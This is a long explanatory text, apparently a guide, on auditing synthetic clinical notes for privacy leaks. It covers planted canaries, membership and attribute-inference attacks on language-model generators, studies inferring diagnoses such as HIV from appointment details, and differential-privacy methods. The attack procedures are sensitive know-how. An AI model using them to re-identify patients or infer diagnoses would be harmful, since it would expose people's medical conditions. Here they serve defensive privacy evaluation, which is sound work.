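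This happens because a language model writes one token at a time. A generator that has perfectly memorised a canary opening with "zinc harbour velvet" can reproduce the rest only after producing those three words. If one note in a billion starts that way, the canary will almost certainly not appear among 10,000 notes. If the canary instead opens with "Patient seen in clinic today", as one note in 1,000 does, about ten of the 10,000 notes will reach the point where the memorised ending could follow.

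A hospital that planted only random strings could therefore find no sign of them in its synthetic notes and wrongly conclude that the notes were safe. Marian's real note is more likely than a random string to appear in them, because it could open like any other note about a fall before it mentions the organ loft.

Meeus and colleagues address this by giving canaries this same structure, with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. They took the opening from a real text and had a language model write the ending, adjusting it so that every type of canary had a similar overall perplexity. The table shows the results of the word-pair attack, using the opening length that worked best for each collection.

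| Canary | Film reviews, AUC | News, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual throughout | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary opening, unusual ending | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary throughout | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The mixed canaries had the highest AUC in both collections, but only the improvement from 0.67 to 0.76 is clearly larger than chance, because with about 500 canaries in each group, each AUC is uncertain by about ±0.03. The ordinary film-review canaries also had 30 words instead of 50, which could have made them harder to detect. On the news articles, canaries with a ten-word ordinary opening had a lower AUC (0.65) than those with no ordinary opening.

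At a false positive rate of 1%, ordinary canaries were the easiest to detect for film reviews and unusual ones were the easiest for news. Mixed canaries were not the easiest in either collection. A hospital should plant all three kinds, since no single kind reliably reveals the most leakage.

### A stronger attack on the text

Counting word pairs can miss much of the leakage. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a second language model on the synthetic text. They scored each canary (planted test record) by how much this training raised the log probability the model assigned to it. The second model can pick up small changes in wording and subject matter spread across thousands of synthetic texts.

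They tested the method on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, using Gemma 3 12B as both the generator and the second model. They planted 3,000 canaries, kept another 3,000 as controls and generated 100,000 synthetic emails. They made some canaries by asking a language model for a plausible company email at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Their example at a temperature of 2 starts like a normal email but soon stops making sense.

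The table shows the share of canaries each attack identified at a 1% false positive rate, after the researchers planted each canary ten times.

| Canaries | Word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary opening, unusual ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Generated at a temperature of 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

An evaluator who used only the word-pair attack would have concluded that the text revealed almost nothing. That attack did worse here than in *The Canary's Echo* partly because Mitchell and colleagues did not use reference models. The best canary also depended on the attack, as the mixed design did best with word pairs but not with the second model.

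The second model identified between 1.8% and 2.8% of canaries planted only three times, not far above the 1% expected from guessing. Attacks on the generator were still much more successful than attacks on its text. Mitchell and colleagues say a low-leakage result is necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private.

### Attaching random labels to real patients

Invented canaries don't reveal which real patients a generator has memorised. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, tried to measure this using structured records from MIMIC-IV, in which each patient is a sequence of coded clinical events. They added a random label, either A or B, to the end of every real patient's sequence. Because the label is random, a model can predict it reliably only if it has memorised that patient's record.

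If π is the probability the model gives the correct label, counting only A and B, the patient's score is:

score = 2π − 1

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 scores 0.8, one that gives the labels equal probability scores 0, and one that gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 scores −0.8.

Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a small GPT-2-style model to 1,000 patients. The mean score was 0.969 for these patients and −0.002 for 28,560 held-out patients. The model often strongly favoured one label for a held-out patient, but was wrong about as often as right. Its confidence about any one patient was therefore not evidence of memorisation.

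This experiment was a positive control. It tested whether the method detects memorisation that the researchers had created on purpose, and does not estimate the risk from a realistic generator. Stibbe and colleagues designed the model for about 230,000 patients, so training it on 1,000 made memorisation almost inevitable. They tested the model itself, not synthetic records or clinical notes.

A high label score also does not prove that an attacker could extract a patient's medical history. When Stibbe and colleagues gave the model enough of a training patient's record, it continued the record almost perfectly. It did much worse for held-out patients. But nearly all the training patients had label scores close to the maximum, so the experiment could not show whether the records of patients with higher scores were easier to reconstruct.

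The method may also miss a small group of exposed patients, because a guess between two labels is right half the time. Suppose a model has memorised ten patients out of 1,000 and is confidently right or wrong at random about the rest. Those ten would raise the mean score by about 0.01, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.03. A random four-digit code would give stronger evidence about each patient, because a model would rarely rank the right code first by luck.

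### What can change a canary's score

Evaluators usually repeat canaries because a single copy leaves a weak signal, but the results may then be a poor guide to whether a model memorises details that appear only once. In a test of Term2Note, for example, *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* found that three of five canaries planted 100 times resurfaced in notes generated without differential privacy, but few details about a patient appear that often in the same words.

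A canary's rank can change greatly even when the number of repetitions is fixed. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in non-medical training data and measured their exposure in the fine-tuned models. The highest possible exposure was 13.29.

Exposure depends partly on when the canaries appear in training. In an email-rewriting task, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted each code, or canary, eight times. Median exposure was 3.26 when all eight copies came in the first fifth of training and 6.80 when they came in the last fifth. In a task that sorted bank customers' questions, the effect reversed when the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, fell towards the end of training, with a median of 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. Evaluators should therefore spread canaries throughout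 training and use the same learning-rate schedule as for the release.

A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. In the banking task, codes planted four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary had four copies. The median rose to the maximum when the training data also included canaries with different numbers of copies. A hospital that plants some canaries once and others 16 times in the same run may therefore overestimate how well the generator has memorised the rarer ones.

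Showing the model the code in its input had the largest effect. When the customer's question included the code and the model had to reproduce it in its answer, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. The model had learned to copy the code from the question and could not recall it when the researchers removed it from there. When they masked the code in the question but kept it in the answer, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions.

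Tests of generators that write notes from a list of medical terms could underestimate memorisation. If Tobias's locker number is in both the list and the note, the generator may learn to copy it from the list, and the test will find little memorisation. It could still memorise details that appear only in the notes, such as Marian's fall. Evaluators should therefore put some of the random content only in the notes. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low risk under one testing procedure is not sufficient evidence of low risk under another.

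### Do canaries represent real patients?

Carlini and colleagues recommend strange canaries for estimating the worst case and ordinary ones for something closer to the average. For synthetic text, the strangest canaries are not the worst case, and nobody has established which kind best represents an unusual patient. Canaries that are easy to detect in a model are only slightly more likely than others to be detectable in the text it generates. *The Canary's Echo* reports that the two sets of detection scores had a correlation of 0.20 for film reviews and 0.23 for news. A test on the generator is therefore a poor guide to which patients the released notes expose.

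Chance also affects which canaries show up in the synthetic text. The film-review canary that the word-pair attack identified most confidently contained the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row. The repeated phrase appeared in the target model's synthetic text but not in text from the two reference models that had also trained on the canary. A hospital that tested only one of those two models could have missed the leak. Repeating the test would give a more reliable estimate of how the generator behaves, but *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which tests a method that generates text without training a model, notes that repeated trials are expensive in production.

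The hospital also needs to check the collection it will release, whatever the results of other runs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training data of the generator intended for release, which allows this check without training a second generator. The canaries may reduce utility only slightly. Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic film reviews and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy was 91.5% without canaries and between 89.3% and 91.6% with about 6,000 planted records. However, some synthetic notes may then describe Tobias Wren or other invented patients, and the hospital would have to find and remove those notes without causing its own test to miss the leak.

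The audit by Amin and colleagues takes fewer resources and does not require canaries. It measures leakage of patients' own details. With canaries, evaluators can control how often a secret appears and be certain that it was random. A hospital with enough resources should use both methods, planting canaries that resemble its most unusual notes and repeating them about as often as clinicians copy text from one note to the next.

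## Testing what can be inferred about a patient without copied text

A generator can retain facts about a patient without retaining the clinician's words, and a search for copied text will not find those facts. Evaluators can test for this by giving a simulated attacker a few facts about a patient and measuring what else the attacker can work out. The hard part is telling whether those inferences came from that patient's record or whether anyone with some medical knowledge could have guessed them.

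### How a few facts single out one person

Suppose Marian Holt's city has 250,000 women. If one in 80 of them is 58, and one in 200 of those breaks a wrist in a given year, about 16 women match both details. Probably only Marian also plays the organ in a cathedral. A synthetic note could include all of this without using her name or any phrase from her record.

Medical details also narrow down which patient a note could describe. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, the Term2Note paper, examined combinations of terms as well as the single terms that made more than half of the MIMIC-IV notes unique. In some sections, such as the clinical course and the medications, over 96% of notes had a combination of terms that no other note shared.

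The 96% does not mean that an outsider could identify 96% of the patients. Long drug lists are almost always unique, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten drugs from 100, but few attackers know a patient's whole list. A combination that is unique in one hospital's database may also fit people treated elsewhere. However, counting by note instead of by patient misses rare details that clinicians copied from one of a patient's notes to another.

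A hospital can't solve the problem by adding rare facts to the list of identifiers to remove. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that no set of rules could tell software what to remove from free text, because whether a detail is private depends on its context. "Plays the organ" is harmless in most notes but identifies Marian when it appears beside her age and injury.

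### Measuring attribute disclosure

To measure attribute disclosure, evaluators choose a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis, and decide what the attacker already knows. The attacker uses the released text to infer that fact for many patients, and the evaluators count how often the inference is right.

That count needs a baseline. If a synthetic collection shows that people who take antiretroviral drugs usually have HIV, someone who knows which drugs Marian takes can infer her diagnosis. They could also have inferred it from a textbook, or from a synthetic collection made without her note. Predicting a disease from age and sex likewise relies on patterns in a population. Such an inference leaks information from Marian's record only if including the record made the inference more accurate.

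Evaluators can estimate the difference by running the same attack on held-out patients:

leak = accuracy for source patients − accuracy for held-out patients

Suppose the attacker knows three facts about each of 1,000 source patients and 1,000 held-out patients. For each patient, the attacker finds the synthetic note that best fits those facts and assumes the patient has the main diagnosis in that note. If the diagnosis is correct for 180 source patients and 140 held-out patients, the leak is 18% minus 14%, or four percentage points. About 40 of the 180 correct inferences are probably due to leakage, although the totals do not show which 40. Without the held-out group, a hospital might have reported all 180 as disclosures.

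Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare condition. If 1% of patients have HIV, an attacker who guesses nobody has it is right 99% of the time. Pilgram and colleagues point out that AUC avoids this problem, but that evaluators have to judge precision and recall against the condition's frequency.

Some difference is likely even with a good generator, because models usually predict less well for people outside their training data, so a hospital must decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. Pilgram and colleagues' expert panel leaves correct inferences about people outside the source data to a broader ethical framework. This is reasonable when measuring leakage, but a held-out patient could still be harmed if an employer inferred their diagnosis.

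The result also depends on which facts the attacker is assumed to know, and experts disagree about how to choose them. Two of the panel's 13 members opposed basing the tests on a chosen set of knowable facts. Obesity, for instance, is visible to everyone, while patients with interstitial nephropathy, a kidney disease, may not recognise the term. Giving the attacker every fact may not produce the highest risk estimate, because synthetic records rarely match a real one in every detail. In the panel's simulations on tables with 20 columns, even the highest estimated membership risk fell sharply when the attacker had to match all 20. Evaluators should therefore try several smaller sets of facts and report the worst result.

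### What appointment details revealed about diagnoses

In an early study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried to recover patients' names and conditions from BERT, an older type of language model, after training it on MIMIC-III. Their simple probes did not meaningfully extract sensitive information. As with a failed membership attack, this could mean either that the model was safe or that the probes were too weak.

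Ronaghi and colleagues ran a much more demanding test in 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, for three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the United States. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses or events: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. The researchers chose these patients to estimate an upper limit on the harm.

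The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note. GPT-5, another language model, then judged whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. To keep the prompts from revealing the diagnosis, the researchers removed drugs linked to it and excluded patients whose prompts mentioned it.

For each diagnosis, the researchers compared four groups of 100 patients, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Two groups were in the training data and two were not, and one group in each pair had the diagnosis. If the model was better at identifying the diagnosis for patients in the training data, the difference was evidence of a leak.

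The table shows the AUC for patients in the training data. The last column shows how much higher their average AUC was than the average for patients outside the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Difference due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
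| The same facts, name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

An attacker with only public facts about a patient performed close to chance. Adding a name and some medications improved the results slightly, but by almost as much for patients whose notes were not in the training data. The leak appeared when the attacker had the details on an appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk might see. For HIV, the AUC was 0.32 higher for patients in the training data than for other patients, for whom it was about 0.50, no better than guessing. For abortion, the difference was 0.29, and the AUC for patients outside the training data was about 0.62.

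Depression was much harder to identify, with an AUC of 0.58 from appointment details. The averages therefore do not show the large differences between diagnoses, and a hospital that tested only common diagnoses could miss the most harmful disclosures.

More copied text did not mean more reliable information about a patient's diagnosis. When the attacker also had the patient's main complaint and the story behind it, an average of 85.6% of each generated note matched the patient's real notes word for word, compared with 4.8% when the attacker had only public facts. Yet the AUC for HIV fell from 0.82 with appointment details to 0.75 with this extra information.

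### How far to trust the diagnosis scores

The AUC covers only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. Across all levels of knowledge, an average of 32% of notes mentioned HIV and 33% mentioned abortion. An AUC of 0.82 therefore measures the model's accuracy in notes that mentioned HIV, not how often an attacker would learn a patient's status.

With appointment details, every note that said a patient had HIV was correct. However, 45.5% of the patients in this test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of those in the training data. The test included only about 109 patients without HIV, so even with no false positives among them, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, if 0.9% of patients had HIV, about three-quarters of positive results would be wrong, even if the model identified every real case.

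The matching was also weaker for HIV than for most of the other diagnoses. Among patients with HIV, the balance of men and women differed by 0.43 standard deviations between those inside and outside the training data, while researchers usually aim for less than 0.1. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the result, because with public facts such as gender, being in the training data made almost no difference on average. But it makes the exact size of the HIV leak less certain.

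Ronaghi and colleagues also found that the automatic judge overcounted disclosures. A person who checked 300 of its decisions disagreed with 19 of the 51 findings that a note disclosed the diagnosis. In 15 of those 19, the only evidence was symptoms that fit many conditions, such as poor sleep. For generated notes, the researchers then reviewed all 1,084 positive decisions based on symptoms alone and reversed 890. The published scores include these corrections. A hospital that relies on a language model to count disclosures should have people check a sample, particularly where the evidence is indirect.

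These results come from attacks on a model, not from a released synthetic dataset, so they do not show how many diagnoses a reader could learn from published synthetic notes. The model was trained on identifiable notes, so a name and date of birth could single out one patient's record. If a generator were trained on notes without names, a name could not single out a record in this way, but the generator could still connect Marian's illness with her accident.

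### When copied text is a false alarm

When the attacker had appointment details, 95.9% of the notes that Ronaghi and colleagues generated contained at least one memorised passage of 30 or more tokens. But 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

In the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms for each part of the body, about 87.5% of the memorised tokens were template text. But the history of the present illness was mostly specific to the patient and clinically revealing.

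The researchers also searched the whole training collection for each memorised passage and found that 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. These figures overlap with the 36%, so they cannot be added together.

The researchers identified templates using a list of 73 section headings and six rules for common patterns. They checked 100 passages of each kind by hand and found that all of the template passages and 94% of the revealing ones were correctly labelled. A hospital could apply the same method to matches in synthetic notes, but it would have to write rules for its own templates.

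Evaluators should not rely on the rules alone to decide what is safe. Under these rules, a line stating when a named doctor last reviewed a record counts as template text because its format is standard. Yet visit dates and clinicians' names were among the details that made it possible to infer diagnoses in the same study. Evaluators should check any template text for names, dates and places before they discount it.

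Removing every repeated passage as boilerplate can also hide a real leak. Many generated notes combined passages from different visits, drawing on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes. Of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes, so this filter would delete them. Evaluators should discount a passage only if it recurs across different patients.

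### Matching de-identified notes to patients

Researchers have also tested whether language models can identify patients from real notes after software has removed the identifiers. Each of these notes still describes one patient, so they usually carry more risk than synthetic notes that blend many patients. The results are therefore more relevant to a hospital that rewrites its notes one at a time than to one that generates blended notes.

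In the New York study by Jiang and colleagues, the model recovered patients' sex from de-identified notes with more than 99.7% accuracy. It predicted all six personal attributes better than chance after training on only 1,000 notes. A simple calculation explains why the attack rarely named the right person even so:

chance of naming the patient = chance that the group includes the patient ÷ number of people in the group

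If the group includes the right patient half the time and contains 150 people, the attacker's chance of picking that patient is 0.5/150, or 0.33%, which is close to the highest rate the study found. If the attacker also knew that the patient had an unusual job, and only two people in the group had that job, the chance would rise to 25%.

Morris reported a much higher rate, 9%, for heart-failure patients in a database of several thousand. About half of the correct matches in heavily masked notes depended on indirect clues. In one case, age, gender and city were enough, because nobody else in the database shared all three.

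The 9% is probably too high for a typical note, because the researchers made the attack work by choosing notes whose opening text contained the most details from the patient's profile. When they first tried each patient's first available note, the model matched only 5% correctly. After they changed the selection and let the model read more text, it reached 90.28% on its training notes. The attacker also needed a profile of every patient and tens of thousands of similar notes for training. A hospital has both and can run the test on itself, but an outsider usually doesn't have them.

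### Matching rewritten and synthetic records

Xin and colleagues tested synthetic text alongside other ways of protecting the same medical exam descriptions. Their simulated attacker used three paraphrased facts to find a matching record.

The table's second column is a conventional privacy score based on shared wording (1 minus ROUGE-L), where higher is supposed to be safer. The last column is the share of the original information that the attacker could still infer.

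| Version of the text | Privacy score from wording | Information still inferable |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0.71 | 85% |
| Identifiers removed by a commercial tool | 0.73 | 74% |
| Personal details removed, then paraphrased | 0.83 | 67% |
| Synthetic, without differential privacy | 0.76 | 48% |

The wording score was 0.71 even for the original text, mainly because its search for shared words often found the wrong record when the attacker's facts were paraphrased. Paraphrasing the records improved the score to 0.83, but the attacker could still infer two-thirds of the information. A hospital relying on this score would have seen little difference between publishing the originals and publishing synthetic text.

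As a baseline, the three known facts alone revealed about 20% of a description, so the synthetic records added at most 28 percentage points, some of which may be coincidence.

The way the researchers generated the records probably also raised the figure. For each patient, they gave the generator the exam question and its correct answer and asked for a matching description. The answer often depends on the diagnosis, so the prompt contained some of the patient's information. A hospital would create a similar link if it generated each note from one patient's diagnosis codes, but not if it sampled notes without basing each one on a particular patient.

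A second collection, of conversations with a chatbot, shows how much this could matter. Its generator received no such prompt, and the attacker could infer only 17% of the original information from the synthetic record that seemed to match, compared with 35% from the known facts alone. An attacker who trusted that record might have believed false things about the person.

The risk also depends on what the attacker knows. After the commercial tool removed identifiers from the medical descriptions, an attacker who knew the first three facts, usually including age, sex and main complaint, found the right record 62% of the time. An attacker who knew the last three, more often details such as laboratory results, found it 82% of the time. A test that assumes the attacker knows only basic demographics could therefore underestimate the risk from someone who knows more, such as a former employee.

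### What the synthetic notes can show on their own

An outside researcher who has only the synthetic notes can run some of these tests but can't confirm a leak. The table compares four approaches.

| Test | What it needs besides the synthetic notes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search for rare combinations of facts | Nothing | Whether the combination belongs to a real patient |
| Ask people to identify patients | Public information, and someone at the hospital to check their answers | What relatives, colleagues or staff already know |
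| Match known facts to synthetic notes | Source and held-out notes | Attackers with different facts or a better search |
| Prompt the generator | The generator, and patients inside and outside its training data | Whether the details appear in the published notes |

A search for rare combinations gives reviewers a list of notes to read first, but they can't tell from it whether the generator copied a real organist with HIV or invented one by merging two patients. The search can also miss a serious leak. If a hospital used Marian's record as the example for 1,000 synthetic notes, the organ loft and the antiretroviral drugs might appear together hundreds of times, and the combination would seem common. Evaluators with access to the source notes should count how many real patients share the combination.

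People can notice clues that software is not designed to detect. Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *How do we measure privacy in text?*, reviewed 47 papers and recommended "motivated intruder" tests, in which a person tries to identify someone using web searches or specialist knowledge. These tests are expensive and hard to repeat consistently. The hospital must also check each proposed match privately, because a confident intruder may have picked the wrong person.

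Nine of the 47 papers measured whether text revealed particular attributes, and most published attacks of this kind tried to infer traits of the writer, such as a reviewer's gender. In a clinical note, the writer is the clinician. A hospital that used one of these tests unchanged could show that its notes don't reveal who wrote them, but learn nothing about whether they reveal patients' attributes. Ren and colleagues also warn that a drop in an attacker's accuracy does not mean the attribute is fully protected.

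The most direct test of what a reader could learn from a release is to match known facts about source and held-out patients to the synthetic notes and compare the results. This test works poorly for the rarest diagnoses. If a hospital has 40 patients with HIV and splits them evenly between the two groups, an attacker might infer the diagnosis for 14 of the 20 source patients and 10 of the 20 held-out patients. Chance could easily produce that difference of 20 percentage points. For conditions this rare, reviewers should read every synthetic note that mentions the diagnosis and compare its other details with the hospital's patient records.

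## Generating notes under differential privacy and checking the guarantee

Privacy tests can only set a lower limit on the risk, because a stronger attack might find more. Differential privacy sets an upper limit by restricting how much any one record can affect the output, and this limit holds even against attacks not yet invented. The blog *Ted is writing things* describes the two approaches as complementary in principle, but finds serious flaws in the existing empirical privacy metrics. A hospital that relies on differential privacy needs to know how strong the limit is, which records it covers and whether the software enforces it.

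### What epsilon means

Take two collections of source notes, D and D′, that are identical except that D includes Marian Holt's note. A generator, M, works partly at random, so either collection could lead to many different outputs. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit.

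Suppose S is the set of all synthetic collections that mention a fall from an organ loft, and the chance of producing one is 1 in 10,000 when Marian's note is excluded. Ignoring delta, including her note can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000 if epsilon is 1. If epsilon is 8, the limit is almost 30%, because e^8 is about 2,981.

Epsilon also limits what an attacker can conclude. If the attacker starts with a probability p that Marian's note was among the source notes, the highest probability they can reach after seeing the release is:

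e^ε × p / (e^ε × p + 1 − p)

| Epsilon | Highest belief, starting at 1% | Highest belief, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

These are limits, not predictions, and a real attacker may learn far less.

Sun and colleagues describe the guarantee as a limit on how well any membership attack can perform. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an epsilon of 1 means that no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. An epsilon of 8 would allow an attack to identify 99.97% of them.

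The guarantee does not cover conclusions that an attacker could reach without Marian's record, such as inferring that she has HIV from her antiretroviral drugs. Near and Darais (2023) stress this point in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which examines the 2020 US census, derives separate limits for different kinds of inference and argues that a single number need not sum up the protection.

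### Why delta matters

In an extreme example from Near and Darais, a program that publishes one randomly chosen person's data in full can still satisfy differential privacy if delta is larger than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset.

Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used a delta of 0.00001 with 44,215 training notes from MIMIC-III. With that delta, the definition of differential privacy would allow a program that has a 44% chance of publishing one random note in full (44,215 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.44). Their training method adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) and does not fail in this way, but delta should still be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of training notes, so that the guarantee itself makes such a leak unlikely.

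A developer can also report a smaller epsilon for the same guarantee by choosing a larger delta. Near and Darais describe one guarantee whose epsilon is 1.45 when delta is 10⁻² and 4.39 when delta is 10⁻²⁰. Epsilon values are comparable only if delta and the unit of protection are the same.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The most common method, DP-SGD, changes how a model learns during fine-tuning. For each note, ordinary training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that sets how far and in which direction to adjust each weight. DP-SGD limits and blurs each note's contribution:

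1. The software picks a random batch of source notes.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each note.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, C, the software shrinks it to length C. This is called clipping.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the model's weights.
6. After training, an accounting program combines the privacy cost of all the steps into one epsilon for the chosen delta.

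Suppose C is 1. The software leaves a routine note's gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. The model predicts Marian's note poorly, so the note's gradient has length 10, and the software divides it by ten. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) trained models on Reddit posts using a σ of 0.68 for an epsilon of 4 and 1.35 for an epsilon of 1. With values like these, the noise in any one direction is about as large as the most Marian's note can contribute.

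If 500 notes in the batch each push the model in the same direction with a length of 0.5, their pushes add up to 250, and the noise barely matters. The model can therefore learn how discharge summaries usually begin without learning about the organ loft. Large batches help common patterns stand out from the noise, which is why Ramesh and colleagues used 1,024 notes per batch for private training and 32 for non-private training.

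After training, the guarantee covers the weights and anything the hospital produces from them without using the source notes again. The hospital can generate any number of notes, or discard the clumsy ones, without increasing epsilon. Term2Note, the generator in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, relies on this property when it keeps the most fluent of several versions of a note.

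If the hospital deletes every synthetic note that matches a source note, the original epsilon no longer covers the release, because the choice of what to delete depends on the source notes. Deleting a copied passage may still be the right decision.

Prompts can also fall outside the guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues prompted their generator with diagnosis codes, sex and ethnicity, and sampled the codes from their distribution in the training data. The noise added during training does not protect that distribution. If only one patient had a particular combination of codes, a prompt containing it could reveal that the combination was in the data.

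### Choosing among texts from a public model

A hospital can instead use a public model that has never trained on its notes. The best-known method of this kind is AUG-PE, which uses the source notes only to choose among texts the model has already written:

1. The model writes a large set of notes from a general prompt.
2. The software converts the synthetic and source notes to embeddings, and each source note votes for the synthetic note most similar to it.
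3. The software adds random noise to the vote counts.
4. It keeps the notes with the most votes and asks the model to write variations on them.
5. It repeats the process for several rounds. Each round uses the source notes again, so the privacy cost grows.

Suppose 120 source notes vote for a synthetic note about a broken wrist, while only Marian's votes for one about an injured musician. For an epsilon of 1, Ma and Rajtmajer used noise with a standard deviation of 3.68. That noise might change the count of 120 to 117 or 124, which would hardly affect the note's ranking, but it makes a count of 1 indistinguishable from 0. This protects Marian, but it also tends to remove unusual cases from the synthetic collection.

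The public model never receives a patient's text, so a hospital could use a commercial model without sending it any records. Sun and colleagues contrast this with methods that consult the private data for every token, which use up more of the privacy budget each time and make large collections impractical.

### Starting from private text

Ma and Rajtmajer wanted synthetic text that stayed closer to the original than AUG-PE's. Their method, RPSG, starts from a real private text, called a seed:

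1. Pattern rules mask structured identifiers in the seed.
2. A summarisation model writes ten shorter versions, and the software keeps the five that best match the seed's meaning and sentiment.
3. The software scores each version from 0 to 1 for similarity to the seed, adds noise to the scores and picks the highest.
4. A language model turns the chosen version into a realistic text, then rephrases it.
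5. Filters remove the texts that are most similar to the seeds or easiest for another model to predict. The pattern rules then mask identifiers again.

They tested RPSG on Reddit posts about financial hardship and on abstracts of medical papers, not on clinical notes. The table shows the Reddit results. They trained a small model on each synthetic collection and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word in real posts.

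| Generator | Compared with | Other method, epsilon 4 | RPSG, epsilon 4 | Other method, epsilon 1 | RPSG, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | DP-SGD | 4.8% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-2 | DP-SGD | 5.2% | 35.5% | 5.1% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AUG-PE | 32.2% | 24.6% | 32.3% | 24.6% |
| Phi-4 | AUG-PE | 34.6% | 29.6% | 34.5% | 32.5% |

RPSG was far more useful than DP-SGD. It was less useful than AUG-PE but did better on privacy tests. With GPT-4o-mini and no privacy noise, three membership attacks had AUCs of 0.52, 0.59 and 0.44 on RPSG, compared with 0.79, 0.22 and 0.69 on AUG-PE. An AUC of 0.22 is as bad for privacy as one of 0.78, because an attacker can reverse the guesses.

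These scores are weak evidence that RPSG is safer. AUG-PE never gives the model a private post, so AUCs this far from 0.5 may partly reflect differences between the member and non-member posts. Ma and Rajtmajer also set the filter thresholds separately for each model, and acknowledge that small changes to these thresholds can affect the attack results.

A more basic problem is that the formal guarantee covers only the third step, the choice among five versions. The summarisation model has already written all five from the private text. If each mentions a church musician who fell from a gallery, the release will reveal Marian's accident whichever one the software picks. At an epsilon of 1, the choice is almost random, because the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8 while the scores differ by at most 1, but even a completely random choice would not remove details that all five versions share.

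In RPSG, the noise affects which summary the software uses but does not remove information from the summaries. This may explain why RPSG's usefulness hardly changed between epsilon values of 4 and 1. The filters in the last step also compare the synthetic texts with the private seeds without adding noise.

The proof also applies only to values of epsilon up to 1, although the experiments used 2 and 4 as well. RPSG is therefore best understood as a rewriting method with some privacy precautions, and a hospital should test its output as it would any other rewritten notes. Ma and Rajtmajer warn that an attacker might combine many synthetic texts to reconstruct a person's profile, a risk their tests did not examine.

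### Several notes about one patient

Differential privacy protects whatever counts as one record. Near and Darais consider the choice of what counts as a record more important in many ways than epsilon. They distinguish "event-level" privacy, which protects a single entry, from "user-level" privacy, which protects all of a person's data.

Term2Note's privacy guarantee covers single notes, and its developers state that it does not cover each patient. MIMIC-IV-Note averages about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient. If delta is zero, a patient with k notes has an effective epsilon of up to k times the stated value. Two notes at an epsilon of 8 give an effective epsilon of up to 16, which would allow an attacker's belief about a patient to rise from one in a million to 90%. If delta is not zero, it also grows with the number of notes.

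Term2Note's calculation also assumes that its two private components use separate data. One trains on the source notes, and the other takes medical terms from the held-out notes. Because no note is in both sets, the overall epsilon for a note is the larger of the two components' epsilons, not their sum. A patient with a note in each set would still be exposed to both components.

Near and Darais suggest writing down two situations that an attacker might want to distinguish, then checking whether the datasets for those situations differ by only one protected unit. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Marian has HIV. If the diagnosis appears in 12 of her notes, the two datasets differ by 12 notes, so a guarantee that protects one note does not directly cover this case.

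A hospital can protect whole patients by limiting how many notes each contributes. If it keeps at most five per patient, an epsilon of 0.2 per note gives a patient-level epsilon of 1, but this requires more noise than an epsilon of 1 per note. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a compromise that Facebook used for data on shared links. Facebook protected single actions and added enough noise that 99% of users also had a stated level of overall protection, while the most active 1% had less. In a hospital, the patients with the longest records would have the weaker protection.

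### Other things the guarantee does not cover

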